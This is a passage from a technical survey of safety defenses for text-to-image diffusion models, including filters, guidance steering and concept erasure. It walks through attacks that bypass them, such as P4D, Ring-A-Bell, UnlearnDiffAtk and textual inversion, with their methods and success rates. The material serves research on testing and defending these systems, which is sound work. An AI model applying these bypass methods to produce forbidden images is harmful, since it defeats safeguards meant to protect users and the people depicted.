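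In a simplified example, the encoder outputs only a summary $s$ and a detail $d$, both between 0 and 1. The filter blocks a prompt if $s$ is above 0.5, and the generator draws a dragon if $(s+3d)/4$ is above 0.6. A plain dragon prompt has $s = d = 0.9$. An attack cannot return $s$ to 0.9 and also keep it below 0.5. An attack that raises $(s+3d)/4$ instead could find a prompt with $s = 0.4$ and $d = 0.8$. This prompt passes the filter and still produces a dragon, because $(s+3d)/4$ is 0.7. In a real encoder both numbers depend on the same words, so such a prompt may not exist. A better test would search for one by scoring the denoising network's output or the finished picture.

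SafeGuider also had an advantage because its training data included MMA-Diffusion prompts, and the adaptive attack was a modified version of MMA-Diffusion. The attack may therefore have produced prompts similar to those the filter was trained on.

The reported percentages also seem to rest on only a few successes. They fit a set of 218 prompts, in which case 0.46 percent is one success and 1.84 percent is four. Qi and colleagues do not give the attack's search budget, so it is hard to tell whether a longer search or several restarts would have found more. Even at 1.84 percent per prompt, an attacker with 50 independent starting prompts would have about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

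Nobody ran a SneakyPrompt-style search against SafeGuider's decisions, or had a language model write and refine the prompts, which was the most effective of the automated attacks on chatbots. The SneakyPrompt column in the table comes from a fixed collection of prompts. The adaptive test covered only sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SafeGuider also works with FLUX.1, which has a second text encoder called T5, and it reduced the success rate of the I2P sexual prompts on that model from 64.55 to 6.44 percent. However, that test was static, and T5 needed a newly trained classifier whose weaknesses may be different.

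The most important omission may be people who reword their requests. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) presented forbidden content in innocent-sounding contexts, such as art or education, without optimization or access to the model. With four pictures per prompt, their best strategy succeeded 71.5 percent of the time on average on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 86.6 percent for the best optimized attack. They did not test SafeGuider. Its 5.5 percent miss rate on I2P suggests it would do better than most filters, but the people who wrote those prompts had never faced SafeGuider and so had no reason to adjust to its decisions. The embeddings of reworded prompts also lay closer to those of harmless prompts.

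The 1.84 percent counts only prompts that get past the safety score. When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it still produces a picture from the remaining words, and that picture is not always safe. On the P4D prompts, SafeGuider removed 82.57 percent of the nudity that the detector found in the undefended model's pictures, leaving about a sixth. An attacker could aim for prompts that remain harmful after the rewording, but the adaptive test did not cover this attack.

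An outside test also found that SafeGuider greatly reduced unsafe pictures. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, compared SafeGuider with their own defense by checking the finished pictures. With SafeGuider, 11.44 percent of sexual prompts and 8.33 percent of all harmful prompts led to unsafe pictures, compared with 72.64 and 38.19 percent on the unprotected model. The rates with SafeGuider were still several times the miss rates in most of its own tests. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing defense. It also used a fixed set of prompts, so it did not measure how SafeGuider performs against attackers who adapt. Nobody outside SafeGuider's team appears to have published an adaptive test of it.

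In its developers' own test, *AEGIS* withstood an attack that also combined a term for evasion with one that kept the new prompt's embedding close to the original's. The attack could change only a few tokens at the end of the prompt. These restrictions exclude any prompt that produces the same picture but is very different from the original.

### PromptSafe's weaker gate

PromptSafe steers the generator toward a safe version of a request by adding a learned vector $v^*$ to the front of the text embedding, rather than refusing or rewording the prompt. To find this vector, Jing and colleagues had a language model write safe versions of 572 harmful prompts. They then trained the vector so that the generator's noise estimates for a harmful prompt with the vector attached nearly matched those for its safe version.

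Applying the vector at full strength to every prompt would spoil harmless pictures, so a second network, the gate, first estimates how harmful the prompt is. If $\gamma$ is that estimate, from 0 to 1, the generator receives

$$E'(x) = \left[\gamma v^*;\, E_G(x)\right]$$

The semicolon means the vector goes in front of the prompt's own embedding. A harmful prompt should get a $\gamma$ near 1 and the full defense, and a harmless one should get a $\gamma$ near 0 and pass almost unchanged. In the static test, 2.36 percent of harmful prompts led to unsafe pictures.

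Jing and colleagues then attacked both parts of their defense. Interfering with the training of the vector raised the share of unsafe pictures from 6.25 to 9.13 percent. The starting point was not 2.36 percent because the setup was different. This attack requires access to the training process, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

The attack on the gate did more damage. It used projected gradient descent to make limited changes to the single vector that summarizes the prompt. The gate's accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 99.13 to 69.63 percent, and the share of unsafe pictures rose to 11 percent. The gate's average estimate for harmful prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.59, so the defense still worked at more than half strength on average, which may explain why the damage was not greater.

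Unlike the attack on SafeGuider, which had to find actual words, this one changed the prompt's embedding directly. A user who can only type prompts cannot do that, so 11 percent may overstate the risk on a hosted service. But PromptSafe's gate and SafeGuider's classifier are both three-layer networks that classify a prompt by its CLIP embedding, and the gate was easy to mislead once the attacker could change the embedding freely. SafeGuider's resistance may therefore depend less on its classifier than on how hard it is to find text with the right embedding, and its developers tried only one method of searching for such text.

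## Steering the image during generation, and prompts optimized against it

PromptSafe lets a harmful request through but has the generator draw something safe. Many other defenses also steer the generator instead of refusing. The oldest of these subtract an unwanted concept from each noise estimate, and newer ones edit the prompt's embedding or the signals inside the denoising network. Steering makes unsafe pictures much rarer when users aren't trying to get around it. Attackers who optimize prompts against it often succeed, and several recent methods have been tested mostly on prompts made for a different model.

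### Negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion and TraSCE

A negative prompt is a second text that describes what the picture should not contain. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the network's noise estimate with the user's prompt, $\epsilon_u$ its estimate with the unwanted text, and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ its estimate with no prompt. Ordinary guidance starts from $\epsilon_\varnothing$ and moves toward the prompt. With a negative prompt, the program starts from $\epsilon_u$:

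$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_u + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is above 1, the result moves past the user's prompt and further from the unwanted text. This takes no extra computation, because the network still runs twice per step.

The formula works badly when the user asks for exactly the unwanted thing. Then $\epsilon_c$ equals $\epsilon_u$ and the bracket is zero, so the program uses $\epsilon_u$, which is an ordinary estimate for a picture of that thing.

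Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues developed, keeps the unprompted estimate and adds a separate safety term. The network runs three times per step:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\left[\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing - \mu\,(\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing)\right]$$

The program computes the strength $\mu$ separately for each entry of the noise estimate. In the released code,

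$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min\left(1,\; s_u\,|\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u|\right) & \text{if } \epsilon_c - \epsilon_u < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A larger $s_u$ makes the correction stronger, and a larger $\lambda$ applies it to more entries. Suppose an entry is 0.3 without a prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.6 with the unwanted text, and the guidance scale is 3. Without SLD, the program uses 0.9. If $s_u$ is 5, then $\mu$ is 0.5 and the program uses 0.3 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.15) = 0.45. If $\mu$ is 1, its maximum, the program uses 0.

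SLD can also start a few steps late, so that the picture's layout forms first, and can carry part of each correction over to the next step. Its presets include Medium, Strong and Max.

TraSCE, a method from 2024, changes the negative prompt formula so that it starts from the unprompted estimate:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

A user who asks for exactly the unwanted content now gets an image generated without any prompt. A reworded request makes $\epsilon_c$ close but not equal to $\epsilon_u$, so TraSCE also computes a gradient that pushes the latent away from regions where the two estimates are nearly equal.

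### Steering the embedding and the network's activations

SAFREE steers the prompt's embedding before denoising begins. According to Tan, Wang and Wang (2026), in *DTVI*, it collects the embeddings of unsafe keywords and moves the prompt's token embeddings out of the space those keywords span. If the keyword embeddings are the columns of a matrix $C$, the basic operation on a token embedding $e$ is

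$$e' = e - C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top e$$

In two dimensions, with a single keyword at (1, 0), a token at (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0, 0.8), losing what it shared with the keyword and keeping the rest. SAFREE also weakens some frequencies in the latent during denoising. Tan and colleagues object that the text encoder spreads a prompt's meaning over the whole sequence, so editing individual tokens can miss a deliberately disguised request.

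SAeUron works inside the denoising network. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For the activations $x$ at one position in the picture,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\right), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ has 1,280 entries and $z$ has 20,480, but TopK keeps only the 32 largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero. Because so few features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a brick texture or a rabbit's ears.

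To block a concept, Cywiński and Deja score each feature by its share of all feature activity in pictures with the concept, minus its share in pictures without it. During generation, they multiply the top-scoring features by a negative number wherever those features are unusually active. Decoding then subtracts the concept from the activations. One feature per step was enough to block an artistic style, and blocking an object took about two on average.

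SAeUron was tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. A classifier no longer recognized the blocked style in 97 percent of pictures and the blocked object in 84 percent. Generation took about 10 percent longer.

### P4D: imitating an undefended model

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, describe an attack called P4D that looks for words with which a defended model behaves like an undefended one. The attacker has ordinary Stable Diffusion draw a forbidden picture from a prompt $c$, compresses the picture to a latent and adds noise to get $z_t$. The attacker then searches for a new prompt $c^*$ that solves

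$$\min_{c^*}\; \left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c^*)\right\rVert^2$$

P4D searches for a prompt that makes the defended model's noise estimate $\epsilon_{\theta'}$, which includes any safety guidance, match the undefended model's estimate $\epsilon_\theta$. If the estimates match throughout denoising, the two models should produce nearly the same image. The search adjusts a continuous embedding but rounds it to actual vocabulary at every update, so the result is text that anyone can type. P4D requires white-box access to the defended model and a copy of an undefended one, and it used 3,000 updates per prompt.

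For each defense, Chin and colleagues started with prompts that produced unsafe images from the undefended model but not from the defended one. They generated three pictures per prompt and counted a success if a detector flagged any of them. For nudity, two versions of the attack together succeeded for 53 percent of prompts against SLD Max, 55 percent against SLD Strong and 41 percent against negative prompts. They also succeeded for 67 percent against ESD, a concept erasure method. Optimization explains only part of this success, because inserting random words worked for 18 to 23 percent of prompts against the three steering defenses.

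The attack on steering worked better when Chin and colleagues switched the steering off during the search and back on for the test. For the version of P4D that writes a prompt from scratch, the success rate rose from 26 to 41 percent against SLD Max and from 34 to 50 percent against SLD Strong. The rate rose in all six comparisons, but by less than three percentage points in two of them. With steering left on during the search, the 26 percent against SLD Max was slightly below the 28 percent that Chin and colleagues got by shuffling the words of the original prompt.

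They compare this to obfuscated gradients in image classifiers, and the comparison seems apt. An attacker who put SLD into the loss, which is the obvious way to run an adaptive attack, did worse than one who left it out. A tester who tried only the obvious attack would have overestimated SLD. When Chin and colleagues searched with steering off and pooled prompts of three different lengths, they succeeded for 66 percent of prompts against SLD Max, 78 percent against SLD Strong and 60 percent against negative prompts. (Pham and colleagues also got past SLD and negative prompts, by searching for embeddings instead of words.)

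### Ring-A-Bell: attacking without access to the target

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, point out that P4D needs the defended model's weights and an undefended model with a similar design. Their own attack needs only a text encoder such as CLIP, and the attacker prepares the prompts offline, without querying the target.

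The attacker begins with $N$ pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a castle with a dragon" and "a castle". Averaging the differences between their embeddings gives a direction for the concept:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[E(x_i^{+}) - E(x_i^{-})\right]$$

The plus sign marks the prompt that contains the concept. The attacker adds this direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $x$, with strength $\eta$, and looks for words $x'$ whose embedding is close to the sum:

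$$\min_{x'}\; \left\lVert E(x') - \left(E(x) + \eta\,\hat c\right)\right\rVert^2$$

A genetic algorithm does the searching, by keeping a pool of candidate prompts and repeatedly recombining and altering the best ones.

The table shows how often 95 prompts produced nudity, with one image per prompt. The last column counts a prompt as successful if any of three versions of the attack worked.

| Model | Original prompts (%) | Ring-A-Bell (%) | Any of three versions (%) |
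|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, no steering | 52.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 |
| SLD Medium | 30.5 | 91.6 | 100 |
| SLD Strong | 12.6 | 61.1 | 86.3 |
| SLD Max | 2.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 |
| Negative prompts | 4.2 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

The attack also raised the rate on the undefended model, from 53 to 94 percent. Ring-A-Bell therefore works partly by strengthening the request for the concept, not just by disguising it. SLD Medium seems to offer almost no protection against this.

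The pattern was different for violence, where Ring-A-Bell raised the success rate against negative prompts from 28 to 80 percent but against SLD Max only from 16 to 19 percent. Stable Diffusion's safety checker cut the attack's success rate for nudity against SLD Max from 42 to 7 percent. It had almost no effect on violence, as one would expect from a filter whose 17 blocked concepts are all sexual.

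### UnlearnDiffAtk: the diffusion model as its own classifier

A diffusion model can judge which of several prompts best describes a picture. Add noise to the picture, ask the network to estimate the noise with each prompt in turn, and see which prompt gives the smallest error. For a picture with latent $z^*$ and prompts $c_1,\dots,c_K$ that are equally likely beforehand,

$$p(c_i \mid z^*) \approx \frac{e^{-L(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-L(c_j)}}, \qquad L(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z^*_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

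If the average error is 0.5 with "dragon" and 1.2 with "castle", the model gives "dragon" a probability of 67 percent.

UnlearnDiffAtk, which a team led by Yimeng Zhang published in 2023, turns this into an attack. The attacker takes a picture of the forbidden content and lowers $L(c')$ to find a prompt $c'$ that describes the picture well under the defended model. The attacker needs white-box access to the defended model and a suitable picture, but no undefended model during the search.

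The true noise may be a less useful target than an undefended model's estimate. Chin and colleagues tried a similar loss as a baseline. It succeeded for 12 to 27 percent of prompts, and did worse than both versions of P4D against every defense. They conclude that information from both models helps. But their baseline used a different search procedure, so this isn't a direct comparison with UnlearnDiffAtk.

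UnlearnDiffAtk's main targets were models with erased concepts, but Cywiński and Deja ran it against SAeUron, optimizing new prompts with the defense in place. They report that SAeUron's performance dropped only slightly in their main test but sharply for objects, and they attribute the larger drop mostly to the scoring. The attack checks after every update whether a classifier's top answer is the blocked object. SAeUron often removes the object without replacing it, so the top answer is a guess that can count as a success even if the object is missing. The CLIP similarity between the pictures and the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after a successful attack.

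This explanation is plausible. A classifier guessing at random among 20 objects after each of 40 updates would be right at least once 87 percent of the time. The guesses would not really be independent, because each prompt is close to the previous one, but even a fraction of that rate would distort the result.

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier failed to recognize the blocked object in 83.7 percent of cases before the attack and 34.2 percent after it. The paper also found visible damage, such as gray patches, in 57 percent of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 2 percent without steering. The negative multipliers push activations far outside the range the denoising network normally handles.

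Their alternative uses the autoencoder only to locate the object, then overwrites those positions with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. This cut the share of damaged pictures to 16 percent, but under attack the classifier failed to recognize the object only 28.3 percent of the time. This result doesn't settle the argument about scoring, because the classifier still has to name one of the 20 objects even when a clean picture contains no object.

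The SAeUron test may also have been too weak. It allowed 40 updates per prompt, compared with P4D's 3,000. TopK also makes gradients unreliable, because a tiny change in the input can switch a feature on or off. It is the same operation as k-winners-take-all, the classifier defense that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to almost zero accuracy. Searching for prompts with the defense switched off worked against SLD, but nobody seems to have tried it against SAeUron.

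### How developers tested newer steering methods

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares the network's activations for prompts with and without a concept and marks the places where they differ most. During generation, it overwrites the activations in those places with stored ones from the prompts without the concept.

DTVI, Tan and colleagues' method, steers twice. It first moves the whole prompt embedding away from directions associated with seven unsafe categories. Then, in the layers that connect words to parts of the picture, it removes whatever still points in an unsafe direction. If $h$ is a layer's output and $v_k$ is the unsafe direction for category $k$, the program uses

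$$\tilde h = h - \sum_k \max\left(0,\; \beta\,\langle h, v_k\rangle\right) v_k$$

The term in angle brackets measures how far $h$ points along $v_k$, and $\beta$ sets the strength. DTVI does this for every prompt, so making a request look harmless to a gate like PromptSafe's doesn't help an attacker.

*Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) presents a defense that works on FLUX models, which use a different architecture from Stable Diffusion. The defense uses simple classifiers trained to recognize attention patterns that accompany unsafe pictures. Attention is how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word and on other parts of the picture. At every step, the program adjusts the attention to lower the classifiers' scores while staying close to the original pattern, then reruns the network with the adjusted attention.

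The table compares the robustness tests that developers ran on their own methods.

| Defense | Attacks in the test | Did the testers optimize prompts against this defense? | Result | What the developers concede about adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | UnlearnDiffAtk | Yes | Small drop in the main test, large drop for objects | A large drop for objects, which they blame mostly on the scoring |
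| ActErase | MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk | No for MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, unclear for the other two | Average attack success of 0.60% | Nothing |
| DTVI | SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, P4D | No for the last three; they reran SneakyPrompt's search, but its target is unclear | 62 to 99% fewer unsafe pictures | Nothing |
| Introspective Attention Modulation | SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, UnlearnDiffAtk | No sign of it; they used benchmark prompts | Nudity on SneakyPrompt prompts fell from 81.5 to 70.5% | Attackers may reverse-engineer the attention patterns |

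SAFREE's developers likewise relied on published collections of attack prompts.

Azam and colleagues are the most candid about adaptive attackers, but they leave the subject to future work because they consider it part of research on attacks. A defense's designers could reasonably want to leave that work to specialists, but the method is meant to stop people who misuse a model, and those people will presumably try to get around it before the follow-up research is done.

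ActErase's 0.60 percent is the most impressive figure in the table and one of the hardest to interpret. The patch always replaces the same activations with the same stored values. An attacker who knows which activations those are could search for prompts that express the concept through the others. Such prompts may not exist, but the people who produced the reused prompts had no reason to look for them.

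Azam and colleagues' results also depend heavily on which model judges the images. On prompts from I2P, the collection from online communities, a nudity detector flagged 39.6 percent of the images made with their defense, while a vision-language model classified only 1.7 percent as unsafe. Without the defense, the rates were 56.3 and 8.1 percent.

### Why reused prompts measure transfer

An optimized prompt is written to get past a particular defense, for example to make SLD Max draw a forbidden picture. If the same prompt also works against another defense, which researchers call transfer, the two defenses share a weakness. As with any static test, a failure shows only that this particular prompt doesn't work.

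Chin and colleagues' own transfer tests show how misleading reused prompts can be. Of the prompts that P4D found against ESD, 95 percent also worked on SLD Max. In the other direction, only 18 percent of the prompts found against SLD Max worked on ESD. A tester who had only the SLD Max prompts might have concluded that ESD was fairly robust. When the same version of P4D searched against ESD directly, it succeeded for 51 percent of its starting prompts. (The two sets of starting prompts were different, so the 18 and 51 percent are not strictly comparable.)

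Ring-A-Bell is a partial exception. Its prompts don't depend on the target, so running the published ones on a new defense is close to how the attack is meant to be used. The result fairly measures how well the defense works against an attacker who knows nothing about it. This still isn't an adaptive test, because an attacker who knew that DTVI subtracts certain directions could use that knowledge when searching for prompts.

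Optimizing new prompts against a defense doesn't guarantee a good test either, as the SLD results show. A careful tester would search for prompts both with the steering on and with it off, then try all of them on the defended model.

### The designers' case for steering

Many people who see an unsafe picture never asked for one, because generators can produce nudity or gore even from prompts that mention neither. These users aren't trying to get around the defense, so a fixed set of ordinary prompts is a reasonable test of how well steering protects them. Steering does well on such tests. In Hsu and colleagues' test, SLD Max cut nudity from 53 to 2 percent on the original prompts. Across I2P's seven unsafe categories, Tan and colleagues measured an average reduction of 76 percent with SLD Max and 89 percent with DTVI. Steering also still gives the user a picture, while a filter would only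 block the unsafe one.

Steering also leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so a developer can add it to an existing model or update it quickly. SLD and negative prompts need no training, and ActErase took about five minutes to prepare. SAeUron doesn't retrain the generator either, but its two autoencoders took nearly 87 hours to train on one graphics processor. Developers can then use them to block many different concepts.

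Developers can adjust the strength of the steering without making a new model. Azam and colleagues' three settings gave nudity rates of 53.3, 45.5 and 39.6 percent on I2P, with almost no change in how well pictures matched their prompts. A service for schools could use the strongest setting, while a service for medical illustrators could use a weaker one.

However, stronger steering usually has side effects. When Tan and colleagues loosened DTVI's limit on how far it can move an embedding, its success rate rose from 68 to 93 percent, but its pictures of harmless scenes differed more from the undefended model's. When Sun and colleagues used ActErase to block several concepts at once, it almost stopped drawing people. A defense that rarely draws people will score well on any test for nudity, whether or not the attacker adapts.

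## Recovering erased concepts through embeddings and starting noise

Concept erasure changes an image generator's weights, so there is no filter or steering code for an attacker to delete. When a user types the name of an erased concept, the model usually draws something else. But in 2023, Pham and colleagues recovered erased concepts from all seven methods they tested by searching for the right input, without changing any weights. Later attacks search for the right starting noise instead of changing the text. It is less clear what these recoveries prove, because a long enough search can encode part of the picture in the input.

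### How erasure edits a model

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues developed, builds the subtraction used in safety guidance into the weights. The goal is a model that produces a picture $x$ less often the more strongly $x$ suggests the concept $c$:

$$P_{\theta^*}(x) \propto \frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta^*$ for the new ones, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. A noise estimate points, up to a scale factor, in the direction that makes a picture less probable. Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule to $P_\theta(c \mid x)$ therefore turns the goal into a training target for the noise estimate:

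$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The original model computes the right-hand side, and training adjusts $\theta^*$ until the new model's output for the concept's prompt matches it. If one entry of the estimate is 0.3 without a prompt and 0.5 for "dragon", then with $\eta = 1$ the new target for "dragon" is 0.1. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which connect words to parts of the picture, while ESD-u trains the other layers. Both versions set a target only for the model's output when it receives $c$.

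Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. Each cross-attention layer multiplies text embeddings by a matrix, originally $W_0$. UCE replaces it with a matrix $W$ that sends the embeddings $e_i$ of erased concepts to chosen outputs $v_i$, while changing the outputs for a list of preserved embeddings $p_j$ as little as possible:

$$\min_W\; \sum_i \lVert W e_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert W p_j - W_0\, p_j\rVert^2$$

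This is a least-squares problem, so the answer comes from a formula:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i v_i e_i^\top + \sum_j W_0\, p_j p_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i e_i e_i^\top + \sum_j p_j p_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

In an invented example, embeddings have two entries and $W_0$ is the single row (3, 1). The embedding for "dragon" is (1, 0), which gives 3, and the embedding for "castle" is (0, 1), which gives 1. To erase dragons and keep castles, UCE changes the row to (0, 1), so "dragon" now gives 0 and "castle" still gives 1. But UCE leaves the later layers unchanged, so they still draw a dragon whenever they receive a 3, and the embedding (0, 3) still gives 3.

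Forget-Me-Not instead trains the network to reduce its attention to the concept's words. Ablating Concepts trains it to generate a broader or similar concept, and Selective Amnesia trains it to generate substitute images, such as clowns in place of a named actor.

### Searching for one vector

A tool for finding embeddings like (0, 3) already existed. Gal and colleagues had developed textual inversion so that people could put things of their own, such as a pet, into generated pictures. The user supplies a few photographs and adds an invented word to the vocabulary. The program then searches for an embedding $v$ for that word:

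$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the embedding of a short prompt that contains the new word. The loss is the same one used to train the model, except that the weights stay fixed and only $v$ changes. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $v$ has 768 entries, while the denoising network has hundreds of millions of weights.

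Pham and colleagues ran this search on erased models, using pictures of the erased concept. Their attacker has white-box access but cannot change the weights. The search took only 6 pictures for a painting style, 25 for a person or 30 for an object, and usually just 1,000 optimization steps on one graphics processor. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk must produce words, but this attack can use any point in the embedding space, which makes the gradient more useful. However, the result can't be used on a website that accepts only typed prompts.

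Two of the seven methods, negative prompts and SLD, are steering methods. Plain textual inversion could not get around negative prompts and had similar trouble with SLD, so Pham and colleagues added the steering to the loss. When Chin and colleagues searched for words, however, they did better with the steering left out.

### Seven methods and ten objects

To measure recovery, Pham and colleagues generated 500 pictures of each of ten objects and counted how often a classifier's top prediction was the erased object. The original model averaged 77.9 percent. The last two columns of the table omit the cassette player, which the classifier recognized in only 6.4 percent of the original model's pictures.

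| Method | Before inversion (%) | After inversion (%) | Least recovered object (%) | Most recovered object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | Golf ball, 28.6 | Parachute, 94.2 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | Golf ball, 18.6 | French horn, 99.4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | Church and springer spaniel, 0.0 | Parachute, 93.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | Chain saw, 17.8 | Parachute, 92.4 |
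| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | Chain saw, 2.0 | French horn, 87.0 |
| Negative prompts | 28.6 | 76.2 | Tench (a fish), 72.6 | French horn, 99.0 |
| SLD Medium | 23.0 | 79.5 | Church, 72.0 | Golf ball, 98.8 |

The two steering methods failed completely, and SLD Medium ended slightly above the original model. SLD Max was the hardest to bypass, but it can also produce pictures quite different from what the user asked for.

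The attack also worked on other kinds of concepts. For two film actors, the average recognition rate rose from 8 to 67 percent, compared with 91 percent for the original model. Fifty people rated how closely pictures matched an artist's style, and the average rating rose from 1.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. For nudity, a detector's average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171 across 4,703 pictures. The original model's count was only 100, so the search apparently strengthened the request for nudity as well as restoring it, much as Ring-A-Bell does.

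Pham and colleagues conclude that the erasure methods work like input filters. The model stops responding to the concept's name and to similar prompts, but it can still draw the concept.

### Does inversion teach the concept afresh?

Textual inversion is meant to show a model something new, so the example pictures may have taught the erased model what a parachute looks like. If so, the attack would not show whether the erasure had worked. Removing pictures from the training data would also give little protection, because anyone could put the concept back with a few examples.

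Pham and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they tried textual inversion on four film characters with unmodified Stable Diffusion. They searched the training pictures and found many of Sonic and Miles Morales, few or none of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099. Inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. In the second, they trained two small diffusion models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but left all the zeros out of one model's training set. Inversion was worse at producing a zero from that model.

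Both controls support this conclusion, but only weakly. Pham and colleagues published pictures without success rates, and even if results were "worse", the embeddings could still have taught the model some of the concept. Neither control used an erased model.

​ 

The main results seem to contain a better control. The same search, with the same number of pictures, recovered parachutes from the Forget-Me-Not model 93.4 percent of the time and churches 0.0 percent. A method that could teach any object from 30 pictures would not fail so completely on a church. Also, 768 numbers cannot hold much detail about a parachute, so the network has to supply the rest.

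The learned embeddings also produced the erased concept in the original, unerased model. This suggests that the erased model still uses most of the original's mechanisms, since embeddings that relied on something specific to the erased model would be very unlikely to work on the original.

### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

The churches that were never recovered raise the possibility that some methods do remove a concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two mechanisms. In avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever guides it.

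The tests covered seven erasure methods, ten objects and three painting styles. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on pictures of the concept being erased. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. RECE repeats a closed-form edit on embeddings that bring the concept back. STEREO searches for adversarial inputs before its final round of erasure.

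Besides textual inversion, Lu and colleagues tried having the original model do the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model do the rest. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept, except in the last column, which gives the share in which it recognized unrelated concepts.

| Method | Named in the prompt (%) | Textual inversion (%) | Handed over after 5 steps (%) | Handed over after 10 steps (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
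|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The methods score similarly in the first column but differ widely in the second. Those that resisted inversion also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent almost entirely prevented recovery of the erased concept, but the resulting model drew unrelated things recognizably only about half the time.

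These rates depend on the setup. Pham and colleagues recovered about twice as much from ESD when testing nearly the same objects, so a low rate may partly reflect a weaker search.

Results from half-finished pictures are harder to interpret than results from embeddings, because the original model has already set much of the layout after 10 steps. The erased model may only be refining a shape that it could not have started. Lu and colleagues also masked part of a picture and had each model fill the gap. The classifier recognized the concept 62 to 69 percent of the time for every method, but its input was the whole picture, including the unmasked part.

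Their simplest test uses no example pictures and no optimization. It adds extra noise after each denoising step, so that generation can move further from its usual path, and keeps the result that best matches the concept's name. This brought the concept back in 31 percent of cases for ESD-x, 28 percent for ESD-u and 22 percent for UCE, but in only 1 percent for STEREO. Keeping the best of several pictures inflates these rates. Still, the test never shows the model what the concept looks like, so the objection that the attack teaches the model the concept doesn't apply.

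### From embeddings to starting noise

A model can also receive a concept through the noise it starts from. The samplers described so far add fresh noise at each step, but a deterministic sampler, DDIM, does not:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

With DDIM, the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the picture. Image editors use this to work back from a photograph to a starting noise that would produce it, then generate again with a changed prompt.

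*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared text, embeddings and starting noise as ways to recover erased concepts from three models. One of them, Receler, was trained against adversarial prompts. The concepts were ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and frogs, and the table shows how often an object detector found the erased concept in the generated images.

| Input to the erased model | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
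|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
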